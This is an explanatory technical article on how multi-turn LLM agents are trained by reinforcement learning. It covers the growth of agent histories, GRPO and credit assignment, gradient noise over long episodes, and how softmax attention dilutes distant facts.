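# Long-context fidelity and the training signal for multi-turn AI agents

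## How an agent's history becomes its input and its training data

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and a request, such as a command to run a software project's tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. Coding and research assistants work this way, and one task can take a hundred rounds.

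Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the behaviour in the better attempts more probable. Long tasks make this harder in two ways. First, the score usually comes once, at the end, so the training software has to determine which of many actions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Second, the model chooses every action by reading a text that keeps growing, and it may read that text badly. Long-context fidelity is how accurately a model uses relevant information wherever it appears in a long input.

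### The loop of reasoning, action and observation

The loop's usual form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. An action, such as a search or a click, has an effect outside the model and brings back an observation. A thought only adds text that the model can use later, such as a plan or a note on progress.

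A turn is one model output (reasoning plus an action) together with the result that the environment returns, the environment being whatever the actions touch: a folder of code, a website, a text game. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward; many papers say "trajectory". The history is everything in front of the model before it acts, which means the task, its own earlier outputs and the tool results. Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the model's output at turn $t$ and $o_t$ for the result. The history at turn $t$ is then

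$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

and the agent's behaviour is a probability for each possible next output given that history, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, multiply these probabilities to describe the agent's side of a whole episode of $T$ turns:

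$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Each factor is conditioned on a longer history than the one before. The first output depends only on the task, while the hundredth depends on the task and the 99 earlier turns. The model has no other memory of the episode, apart from notes or files that it can fetch again with a tool.

Products differ in what they put into $h_t$. According to *Context windows* in the Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's newer models keep their earlier reasoning in the history by default, while for older ones the software removes it from past exchanges. Some systems also replace older turns with a summary (compaction). These choices change the text the model conditions on, but not the formula.

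### What the model rereads

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, of English. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, including both input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's current models take a million.

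The model connects tokens through a mechanism called attention. To produce a new token, it computes a relevance score for each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the information stored at those positions in proportion to the weights. It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. A fact from turn 3 can influence turn 90 only if some of the weight falls on it or on later text that repeats it, and the weight is divided among tens of thousands of other tokens as well. So a history can fit in the context window and still go partly unused. Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called context rot.

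Suppose an agent works for 100 turns. At each turn, the model generates 300 tokens and the tool returns 1,200. For simplicity, we ignore the length of the prompt.

| After turn | Length of the history | Generated by the model | Total covered, if every turn rereads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 82,500 |
| 50 | 75,000 | 15,000 | 1,912,500 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 30,000 | 7,575,000 |

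After 100 turns of 1,500 tokens each, the history is 150,000 tokens long, but the inputs across all turns total about 7.6 million tokens (1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)). This total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 200 turns would bring it to about 30 million. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) gives the general rule that the input at any turn equals the starting text plus all earlier outputs and tool results. A token that enters at turn 3 is therefore included in the input at every later turn.

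Kumar and Pandey examined 600 published coding episodes from four combinations of model and agent software. The median episode had between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the combination, so the example's 100 turns are ordinary. Its 1,200-token tool results are larger than most of theirs, which had medians of 118 to 286 tokens, and are near the upper end of the range they give for the ninetieth percentile. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a turn. The example's turns are between the two in size.

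The same imbalance between reading and writing appears in everyday use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) logged one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code over ten weeks, 0.99 billion tokens in all. The model read about 260 stored tokens for each token it generated. The worked example gives a similar ratio, about 250, but the match is partly coincidental because the engineer's average call both read and wrote far more than a turn in the example. The amount read per turn rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth. Most of that rise came from earlier tasks that remained in the session's history; within a single task, the amount grew only 1.4-fold.

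Providers reduce the computation a long history requires by caching the intermediate results for text the serving software has already processed. In Kumar and Pandey's simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from such a cache. But as Vartziotis and colleagues point out, each newly generated token still attends to the stored entries, so caching doesn't shorten the history the model has to use.

The model wrote 30,000 of the 150,000 tokens in the example, and training updates it only on those. The other 120,000 came from tools. The training software masks them, so the model isn't trained to predict them, and they affect learning only as context for what the model writes next. Sun and colleagues build this mask into their training objective, and Wolfe describes the same treatment of code output in *Agentic RL*, an overview of training practice.

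### From a final score to an update

The aim of training is to find weights that raise the expected reward. The reward comes from outside the model, often from a test suite or an answer key, and there is no way to differentiate a test suite with respect to the model's weights. The policy gradient method avoids the difficulty by differentiating the probability of the episode. Taking the logarithm turns the product over turns into a sum. The environment's own probabilities also belong in the full product, but they do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out, and what remains is

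$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ makes output $a_t$ more probable after history $h_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline, and it sets the sign and size of the move. An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the formula also works token by token.

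A raw reward is hard to interpret without a baseline, because success on a task the model nearly always solves provides little information. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version of the method as subtracting a baseline from the reward to reduce the variance of the estimate. PPO, an older standard algorithm, trains a second network (a critic) to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline.

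Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. For each task the current model generates a group of $G$ rollouts, a rollout being an episode produced in order to train on it. The software scores them and compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

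Every token that the model generated in rollout $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. This was a modest simplification in the original setting, where each output was a single answer of at most 1,024 tokens. Researchers have since applied the rule unchanged to agents. *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, starts from a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer and a single advantage applied equally to all the reasoning and tool calls in the episode.

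Suppose eight agents like the one in the worked example attempt a task and two succeed. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also uses groups of eight, and its version of the formula gives each successful rollout an advantage of about +1.62 and each failed one about −0.54. All 30,000 generated tokens of a failed rollout receive that −0.54, whether or not they contributed to the failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the outcome provides no training signal.

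Length also affects training through the way the objective is averaged. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each output, so a token in a long output counts for less than one in a short output. Sun and colleagues instead divide by the combined length of all outputs in the group, so every generated token counts equally and episodes in which the model writes more have more influence.

Generating a long rollout takes time, and the model's weights have often changed by the time the training software uses it. The update therefore multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. To limit this correction, clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction its advantage favours. Sun and colleagues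 used a band from 0.8 to 1.28 and let rollouts lag behind the current model by up to five steps. The ratio is meaningful only if both probabilities are conditioned on the same history.

According to Wolfe, GRPO is still the most common choice for training agents. But the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO with a critic for long tasks, partly because compaction had split their episodes into varying numbers of pieces, which were awkward to compare within a group.

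### Credit and conditioning

Each term of the policy gradient pairs an advantage with the probability of an action given a history. A longer history can degrade the advantage estimate, the model's use of the history, or both.

Outcome-only training can distort the advantage because it gives every action in a rollout the same credit. In an example from Zhang's survey, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) adds that a failed rollout may contain many steps that brought the agent closer to the goal, and outcome-only training discourages all of them. Over enough rollouts, training still favors useful actions on average, because they appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. But one episode carries little information about any one of its actions, and the noise in the update grows with the number of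 actions.

A model may have the complete history in its context and still act as if part of it were missing. This is a problem of conditioning, or how the action depends on what came before. Yao and colleagues give a small example from a household text game. Observations already in the context showed that a certain sink did not contain a pepper shaker, but the agent, a 2022 model working without written thoughts, kept producing actions that made no sense. A longer history gives more occasions for the same mistake. This differs from cases where the environment never revealed the fact, in which careful reading would not have helped.

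Misreading the history also distorts credit assignment. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent told to remove a song from every playlist. It had seen the song on two playlists but stored only one playlist per song, so it successfully deleted the song from that one and left it on the other. If the episode fails, the final score doesn't identify the cause. The call that correctly listed both playlists gets the same negative advantage as the step that lost one of them, and the model would have received the same score if it had kept track of both playlists but chosen badly what to delete. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) make it their central criticism of training on returns alone that failures of action selection are hard to separate from failures to estimate the state of the environment. An agent that misunderstands its situation also sometimes succeeds by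 luck, and the update then reinforces the actions that the mistake produced.

In principle, outcome rewards train reading along with everything else, because the gradient passes through the whole network, including attention, and agents that read their histories correctly should succeed more often. It is unclear how many rollouts this takes when the same single number is also used to distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

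Tang and colleagues tried a more direct signal. Their model writes down its beliefs as a list of true-or-false statements before each action, and earns extra reward when the next observation confirms them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a 93.2% success rate on the text game ALFWorld, 20.4 percentage points above GRPO and 7.1 above the best competing method that assigns credit step by step. The 7.1-point gap is more informative because that competitor already assigned credit more finely than GRPO. But the gap does not isolate the effect of misreading, because some of the beliefs concerned things the agent had not yet seen, and the method also changes which actions it compares with one another.

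## Mathematical analysis of credit in long episodes

The update from a single episode depends partly on luck. If the same model attempts the same task again, it samples different actions and may receive a different reward, so training would push the weights in a different direction. The signal is the average update over all possible episodes, and the noise is the scatter around that average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. Averaging the updates from $n$ independent episodes reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so if the single-episode ratio is half as large, training needs four times as many episodes for an equally reliable update.

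### Noise and the number of actions

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, give a short derivation of how the noise depends on length. Write $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the direction in weight space that makes the action at turn $t$ more probable, known as the score. Let $\tilde{R} = R - b$ be the final reward minus a baseline. With one reward for the whole episode, the estimated gradient is

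$$\hat{g} = \tilde{R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

After any given history, the score (the gradient of an output's log-probability) averages to zero over the model's possible outputs. Their probabilities add up to one, so a change of weights that raises some must lower others by the same total amount. The average update is therefore nonzero only when some outputs tend to lead to higher rewards than others.

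The derivation then makes three assumptions. First, the reward is only weakly correlated with any single action's score, so the variance of the product splits into two factors:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{R}) \; \mathrm{Cov}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right)$$

The covariance of a sum contains one term for each turn and one for each pair of turns. The second assumption is that scores from different turns are uncorrelated, which removes the pairs. The third is that every turn's score has about the same covariance, $\Sigma_u$. What remains is

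$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) \approx T \; \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{R}) \; \Sigma_u$$

So the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of the number of turns. Going from 1 turn to 100 multiplies the variance by 100 and the standard deviation by 10.

The second assumption is fairly safe. The scores of different turns are uncorrelated when the reward is left out of the calculation, because a later score averages to zero whatever came before it. The approximation depends more on the first assumption. If the reward had no correlation with any action, there would be no signal, so the approximation suits episodes in which each action accounts for a small part of the outcome. The third assumption fails whenever the model is nearly certain of some actions and unsure of others, because an action that the model was almost bound to take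 has a score close to zero.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment argues against any general rule of this kind. The variance depends on how the action scores vary together, on the baseline and on which episodes the model produces, so it follows no "universal horizon-only multiplier". An earlier section of the survey is inconsistent with this, putting the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than in a single turn. Under the assumptions above, the variance and the number of episodes needed to average the noise away would be 100 times larger, but the ratio would be 10 times worse. Linear growth in the variance is best read as a result for cases where turns are alike and the spread of rewards stays fixed.

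The effect of the noise on individual actions is visible in training data. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found that some actions the same model took in identical states of ALFWorld received a positive advantage in one episode and a negative one in another, depending on what happened later. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks and 53.5% of long ones, although long tasks can be harder for reasons unrelated to credit.

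Zheng and colleagues use their derivation to argue for a different training method, called evolution strategies. This method adds random noise to the weights, runs whole episodes with each altered model, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Each episode uses one random alteration, so the gradient estimate contains no sum over turns. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. The model filled at most one cell per turn and was rewarded only for a full solution. PPO did best at 5 blanks (91% solved) and GRPO at 10 (68%). At 15, the evolution strategy reached 53%, GRPO 41% and PPO 0%.

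This reversal is consistent with the derivation but doesn't isolate the effect it describes. Extra blanks also make a puzzle harder, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and each evaluation set held only 32 puzzles. The untrained model solved about 10% of the 15-blank puzzles. If all were equally hard, roughly four in ten of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would have contained no success at the start of training, and so provided no outcome signal. This problem is separate from the noise that accumulates over turns.

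### Decision density

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) offers a competing explanation of why a shared reward makes training inefficient. It defines a turn as routine if every action the model might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and as critical otherwise. Much of an agent's work is routine. For example, once a coding agent has decided to inspect the test failures, its chance of fixing the bug is about the same whether it runs the full suite, runs the one failing test or opens a cached log. The choice of which file to patch does affect that chance. Decision density, $\rho$, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

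The argument compares two estimators. The trajectory-level estimator, of which GRPO is an example, multiplies the score of every turn in an episode by the same advantage. The turn-level estimator uses a critic to give each turn its own advantage, equal to the change in expected reward that the action caused. At a routine turn, no action changes the expected reward, so a perfect critic assigns zero and the turn adds nothing to the update. The trajectory-level estimator still multiplies that turn's score by the episode's advantage. Because the reward doesn't depend on the routine action, these products average to zero over many episodes, but they are not zero in any one episode, so they add noise to the update and no signal.

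Suppose the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine ones accumulate. The signal stays about the same for both estimators. So does the turn-level variance, while the trajectory-level variance grows in proportion to $T$. The ratio between their signal-to-noise ratios therefore grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and since $T$ equals the fixed number of critical turns divided by $\rho$,

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}} = \Theta(\rho^{-1/2})$$

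where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". Adding 90 routine turns to 10 critical ones lowers the density from 1 to 0.1 and widens the gap about 3.2 times.

The two analyses disagree on this point. Zheng and colleagues argue that the noise depends on episode length even with a good critic, because the gradient still sums a score for every turn. Pernot and Retault would reply that the number of terms in the sum does not matter if most of them are multiplied by zero.

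They tested the law in an artificial game called Diluted Doors. Each episode contains four critical choices, each between four doors, only one of which is correct. The reward is the fraction of critical choices that are correct. Each critical choice comes with 0 to 50 routine choices, which are designed to have no effect on the reward. The policy was a transformer with 30,000 parameters. Across a fifty-fold range of density, a power law fitted the measured gap with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and an exponent of −0.508, compared with the predicted −0.5. The turn-level estimator's signal-to-noise ratio was 17.4 times that of the other estimator at the lowest density and 2.3 times at the highest.

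The benefit in training was smaller. At the lowest density, the trajectory-level estimator needed about 225 training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9, while the turn-level estimator needed 102. With no routine turns, both needed fewer than 80. Step counts also make the turn-level method look more efficient than it was, because its critic ran eight new episodes from every state visited. In a 204-turn game, that adds more than 1,600 rollouts for each original one.

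The theorem and the test both kept the number of critical turns fixed, so they don't show what happens when a longer episode adds decisions that matter. The 2.3-fold gap at full density is a clue, because each door choice has its score multiplied by a reward that also depends on the other three choices, which adds noise to its training signal. A rough calculation for this game puts the gap at about the square root of the number of choices, or 2 for four doors. If that carries over, a single shared advantage would also work poorly in a long episode full of important decisions. Pernot and Retault advise that GRPO-like methods stay competitive at high density, but their evidence comes from a game with only four decisions.

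Pernot and Retault describe the law as an upper limit on the gain in real tasks. Few turns are perfectly routine, and a model that has become almost deterministic on its routine turns adds little noise there. If the critic's errors are random and add noise $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ per turn, the gain becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$, which stops improving once $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ outweighs the decision density $\rho$. A critic can also fail more completely than this formula allows. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's 0% score on the longest Sudoku puzzles to a critic that never learned useful values from the final reward. Nobody has yet measured the decision density of a real language-model agent, and Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on one.

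### The value of one early choice

Both analyses treat the spread of rewards as given. When each additional step is another chance to fail, success becomes rarer with length, and the problem grows much faster. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) analyzes this for a chain of forks. At each fork, the model makes the correct choice with probability $p$. A wrong choice ends the episode with a reward of 0, and getting through every fork earns 1.

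For a given fork, let $P$ be the probability of surviving all later forks. The chance of success is $pP$ before the model chooses and $P$ once it has chosen correctly, so the advantage of the correct choice is the difference, $(1-p)P$.

To estimate that advantage by sampling, the training software lets the model make the correct choice, plays out the rest of the episode and records the reward. Each run returns 1 with probability $P$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $P(1-P)$. The number of runs needed for the estimate's standard error to equal the advantage itself is

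$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2 \, P}$$

For small $P$ this is roughly proportional to $1/P$, and $P$ shrinks exponentially with the number of later forks. With $p = 0.9$, $n$ is about 190 for 10 later forks, about 19,000 for 50, and 3.8 million for 100.

Restarting from the fork many times, as tree-search methods do, doesn't avoid this problem, because each restart still returns 0 unless every later choice is also correct. The many restarts are needed to estimate the value of the correct choice. A wrong choice always returns 0 in this model, so its value needs no averaging, but a single 0 doesn't show that the choice was wrong, because a correct choice followed by a later mistake also returns 0.

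A critic can avoid the exponential by learning each state's value from its own estimate of the next state's value (bootstrapping). The value at one fork is $p$ times the value at the next, so the logarithm of the value changes by a modest amount at each fork, and the critic has to learn a sum of these amounts instead of a tiny product. Li's condition is that the critic's error be small relative to the value. With 100 forks left at $p = 0.9$, the true value is about 0.00003, so a critic that is off by 0.001 can't be used to tell whether the choice was good. The paper predicts that critics trained on logarithms of values will do best on long tasks, but reports no experiment testing this.

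*h1* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its simplified model of long tasks, training directly at full length on outcome rewards requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth, because the language model gains accuracy while it still succeeds often.

These results depend on $p$ staying clearly below 1 and on mistakes being fatal. The exponential also assumes a fixed model, but training that raises the accuracy at each fork also raises $P$, so later rollouts provide information more often.

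### From step accuracy to task length

The same multiplication gives a formula for how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error is fatal, the chance of completing $T$ steps is $p^T$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length derived by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

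$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the model completes about 69 steps with a 50% chance of success. At 0.98 it completes about 34, and at 0.999 about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because improvements that look trivial on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. By the same formula, a slight loss of accuracy while reading a long history greatly reduces the length a model can reach.

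How accurately an agent reads its history also affects training. Consider two agents that choose equally well whenever they have read their history correctly. One misreads it badly enough to fail the episode at 1 step in 100, and the other at 2 steps in 100. Over 100 steps, the first succeeds in 37% of its episodes and the second in 13%. Over 200 steps, the figures are 13% and 1.8%.

GRPO learns from outcomes only when the rewards within a group differ. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability that a group of $n$ independent rollouts contains at least one success and one failure. If each succeeds with probability $q$, it is

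$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all succeed and that all fail. The table applies this formula to the two agents with groups of eight.

| Steps | Success at 0.99 | Mixed groups at 0.99 | Success at 0.98 | Mixed groups at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 61% | 98% | 36% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 13% | 68% |
| 200 | 13% | 68% | 1.8% | 13% |
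| 400 | 1.8% | 13% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

At 200 steps, 68% of the first agent's groups are mixed, compared with 13% of the second's. The remaining groups produce no gradient from the outcome, although other terms in the training objective may still change the weights. One additional error per hundred steps therefore cuts the number of usable groups by about four-fifths. Doubling the error rate has nearly the same effect as doubling the length, so from 50 steps on, the second agent's figures closely match the first's one row further down.

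The first row shows the opposite pattern. On a 10-step task, the less accurate agent produces more mixed groups, 80% against 55%, because the more accurate agent often succeeds in all eight attempts. Moderate failure therefore increases the number of groups that training can use. For the same reason, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the GRPO gradient is largest at a 50% success rate, where the variance of a 0-or-1 reward peaks. Horizon length is usually defined by the same 50% rate, so the more accurate agent gets its strongest outcome gradient from tasks of about 69 steps and the less accurate agent from tasks of about 34. Poorer reading thus shifts the strongest gradient to shorter tasks, and whether this helps or hurts depends on how long the training tasks are.

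A mixed group from a short task does not always provide a useful training signal. In this example, every failure comes from a misreading, so comparing successes with failures gives information about reading but none about which plan was better. The gradient can favour correct reading, but only through an advantage spread over every step of the episode, including those the agent read correctly.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

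Pu and colleagues tracked the composition of groups while training a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten training steps. As the model improved, groups in which every rollout succeeded became dominant, though the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easy ones had stopped. This single training run therefore covered both ends of the table.

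Larger groups help at the failing end. For a task with a 5% success rate, a group of 8 is mixed 34% of the time and a group of 32, 81%. The number of rollouts needed for a given chance $\tau$ of a mixed group is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For 80% of groups to contain both successes and failures at 200 steps, the agent with 0.99 per-step accuracy needs 12 rollouts per task and the one with 0.98 needs 91. At 400 steps, the less accurate agent would need about 5,200. Sampling more can therefore compensate for a low success rate only over a limited range of episode lengths, because the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with length.

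Even when a small group contains a success, the update is erratic. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a lone success among $n$ rollouts an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. In a group of eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38. For the 0.98 agent at 200 steps, about 94% of the mixed groups contain exactly one success, so nearly everything it learns from outcomes comes from strongly reinforcing single episodes, including their routine actions and lucky accidents.

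In Pu and colleagues' experiments, reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the final AppWorld score by 16.4 percentage points. This also cut the number of rollouts at each step to a quarter, so the drop combines the effects of fewer mixed groups and less data. Each setting had only one training run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which all rollouts failed and a model's relative performance. A weaker model also fails more often, so the correlation can't show how much of the poor performance came from missing gradients.

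With sparse outcome rewards, only about 0.2% of rollouts in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) were usable for training, compared with 95% with the paper's own method. Some training systems discard uniform groups and draw new tasks to fill the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the widely used method DAPO does this only after the rollouts have finished, so it keeps the batch full but still spends compute on the episodes it discards. When agents work for a hundred turns, this wasted compute is a large part of the total.

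### Where real agents depart from the formulas

Sinha and colleagues assume constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction only for their calculation, and state that real models break these assumptions. Measured step accuracy tends to fall as a task goes on, so $p^T$ overestimates the chance of an error-free episode when $p$ comes from a short test. Errors also cluster, because an agent that has misread something once may carry the mistake forward. For a given average accuracy, clustering puts the errors in fewer episodes and leaves more episodes error-free, so in this respect the formula underestimates that chance.

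Agents can also recover from errors, as when a coding agent edits the wrong file, sees the tests fail and goes back. And if Pernot and Retault are right that most turns are routine, many misreadings will do no harm. The 0.99 and 0.98 in the example are therefore best understood as the rates at which an agent avoids errors that affect the outcome and are never repaired. An agent can misread its history far more often than once in a hundred steps and still match the first column of the table.

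The reward can also give credit for partial success. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning* reports that partly successful episodes made up 39% to 47% of the samples throughout training on ALFWorld, and that GRPO scored them the same as complete failures. Partial credit would create differences within many groups whose episodes would otherwise score the same, but it could also reward progress in a wrong direction. When Pu and colleagues switched to rewarding the fraction of tests passed, with groups of 32, the score fell by 1.8 points. That is a small change for a single run, and it is weak evidence about groups of eight, where uniform failure is far more common. Assigning credit to individual steps can also create differences within a group whose episodes all have the same outcome.

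The formula for mixed groups uses one success rate for all tasks, but real tasks vary in difficulty. For a given average success rate, this variation always lowers the share of mixed groups. At 200 steps, the more accurate agent succeeds 13.4% of the time. If it never succeeded on half the tasks and succeeded 26.8% of the time on the other half, the share of mixed groups would drop from 68% to 46%. Systematic misreading can produce this pattern. When a model overlooks the same early detail in all eight rollouts of a task, all eight fail, and the outcome provides no gradient for correcting the mistake.

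## Architecture comparisons and the use of distant text

When a model overlooks the same early detail in every rollout, its attention mechanism may be part of the cause. Attention turns relevance scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Each token added to the history increases that sum, so a relevant token can lose weight even if its score stays the same.

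### How a distant fact loses its weight

Suppose one relevant token scores $\Delta$ above $n-1$ competitors, which all have equal scores. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. In the 150,000-token history from the earlier example, it would get 13%. The rest of the attention's output is an average of irrelevant text.

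*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that some dilution is unavoidable. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, as they do in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every weight approaches zero as the input grows. But the lead a token needs to keep its weight grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and training can teach a model to produce larger leads. To keep 96% of the weight among a million tokens, the token in the example needs a lead of about 17 instead of 10.

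Developers can also build the sharpening in by multiplying all scores by $s \ln n$ for a constant $s$. The competing tokens' combined weight relative to the relevant token is then about $n^{1-s\Delta}$, which doesn't grow with length if $s\Delta \ge 1$. How fast the factor should grow depends on how the scores are distributed. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives $\sqrt{\log n}$ for random Gaussian scores and $\log n$ for a geometric model that it describes as closer to practice. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that sets low weights to exactly zero, so additional low-scoring text takes no weight from the relevant tokens.

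A model also has many chances to find a fact. Each layer has dozens of attention heads, each with its own scores, and one head that scores the fact far enough above the other text may be enough. Once a layer has copied the fact to the current position, later layers can use the copy. According to *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), many heads specialise in nearby text even in models with full attention, and a small number connect distant parts of the text.

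In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to name the document in its context that answers a query. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one late attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the whole output shrank by only 36%. Later layers therefore still received a substantial signal, but it came almost entirely from the wrong documents. At 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%.

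Sharpening the scores with the logarithm of the collection's size raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Passing only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%. A conventional search system built from the same model reached 20.2%, down from 95.5% at 500 documents, even though it doesn't use attention across documents. Most of the decline may therefore come from the near misses in a larger collection, with dilution causing the final collapse to near zero. This also weakens one of the supporting results, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, close to the search system's score.

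The distance to a token matters, as well as the number of other tokens competing with it for attention. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. This makes the attention score depend on how far apart two tokens are. A model trained on texts of 32,000 tokens has not been trained on distances of 100,000. Developers therefore slow the rotation and continue training on longer texts.

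Some models leave position encoding out of part of their attention. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained small models in which half the heads used RoPE and half had no position encoding. The heads without it attended to the target token more often but spread their attention more widely. However, adding random noise to the RoPE heads damaged long-context performance more than adding the same noise to the other heads, so using a distant fact seems to require more than the heads that locate it.

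### Combining many facts

An agent often has to combine many parts of its history, for example to work out which of the files it changed over forty turns still need a fix. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on this ability that doesn't depend on dilution. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the input at an arbitrary point into a prefix and a suffix. The only information that can pass from the prefix to the suffix is a summary of at most $a$ bits, computed without access to the suffix, and at most $b$ prefix tokens, selected with access to the suffix. A problem is "BAPO-easy" if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for every input length and every cut, and "BAPO-hard" otherwise.

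Looking up one item is easy, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Deciding whether a string of $n$ bits has more ones than zeros is hard, because the summary has to hold a running count of about $\log_2 n$ bits. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is also hard.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on such problems without written reasoning. Most did consistently well on the easy ones, but at length 200 none beat random guessing on the hard ones. A running count for 200 items needs only 8 bits, so the models failed with very little information to carry, and they did so on inputs far shorter than an agent's history. They showed the same pattern on ordinary text. They were much better at finding the one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

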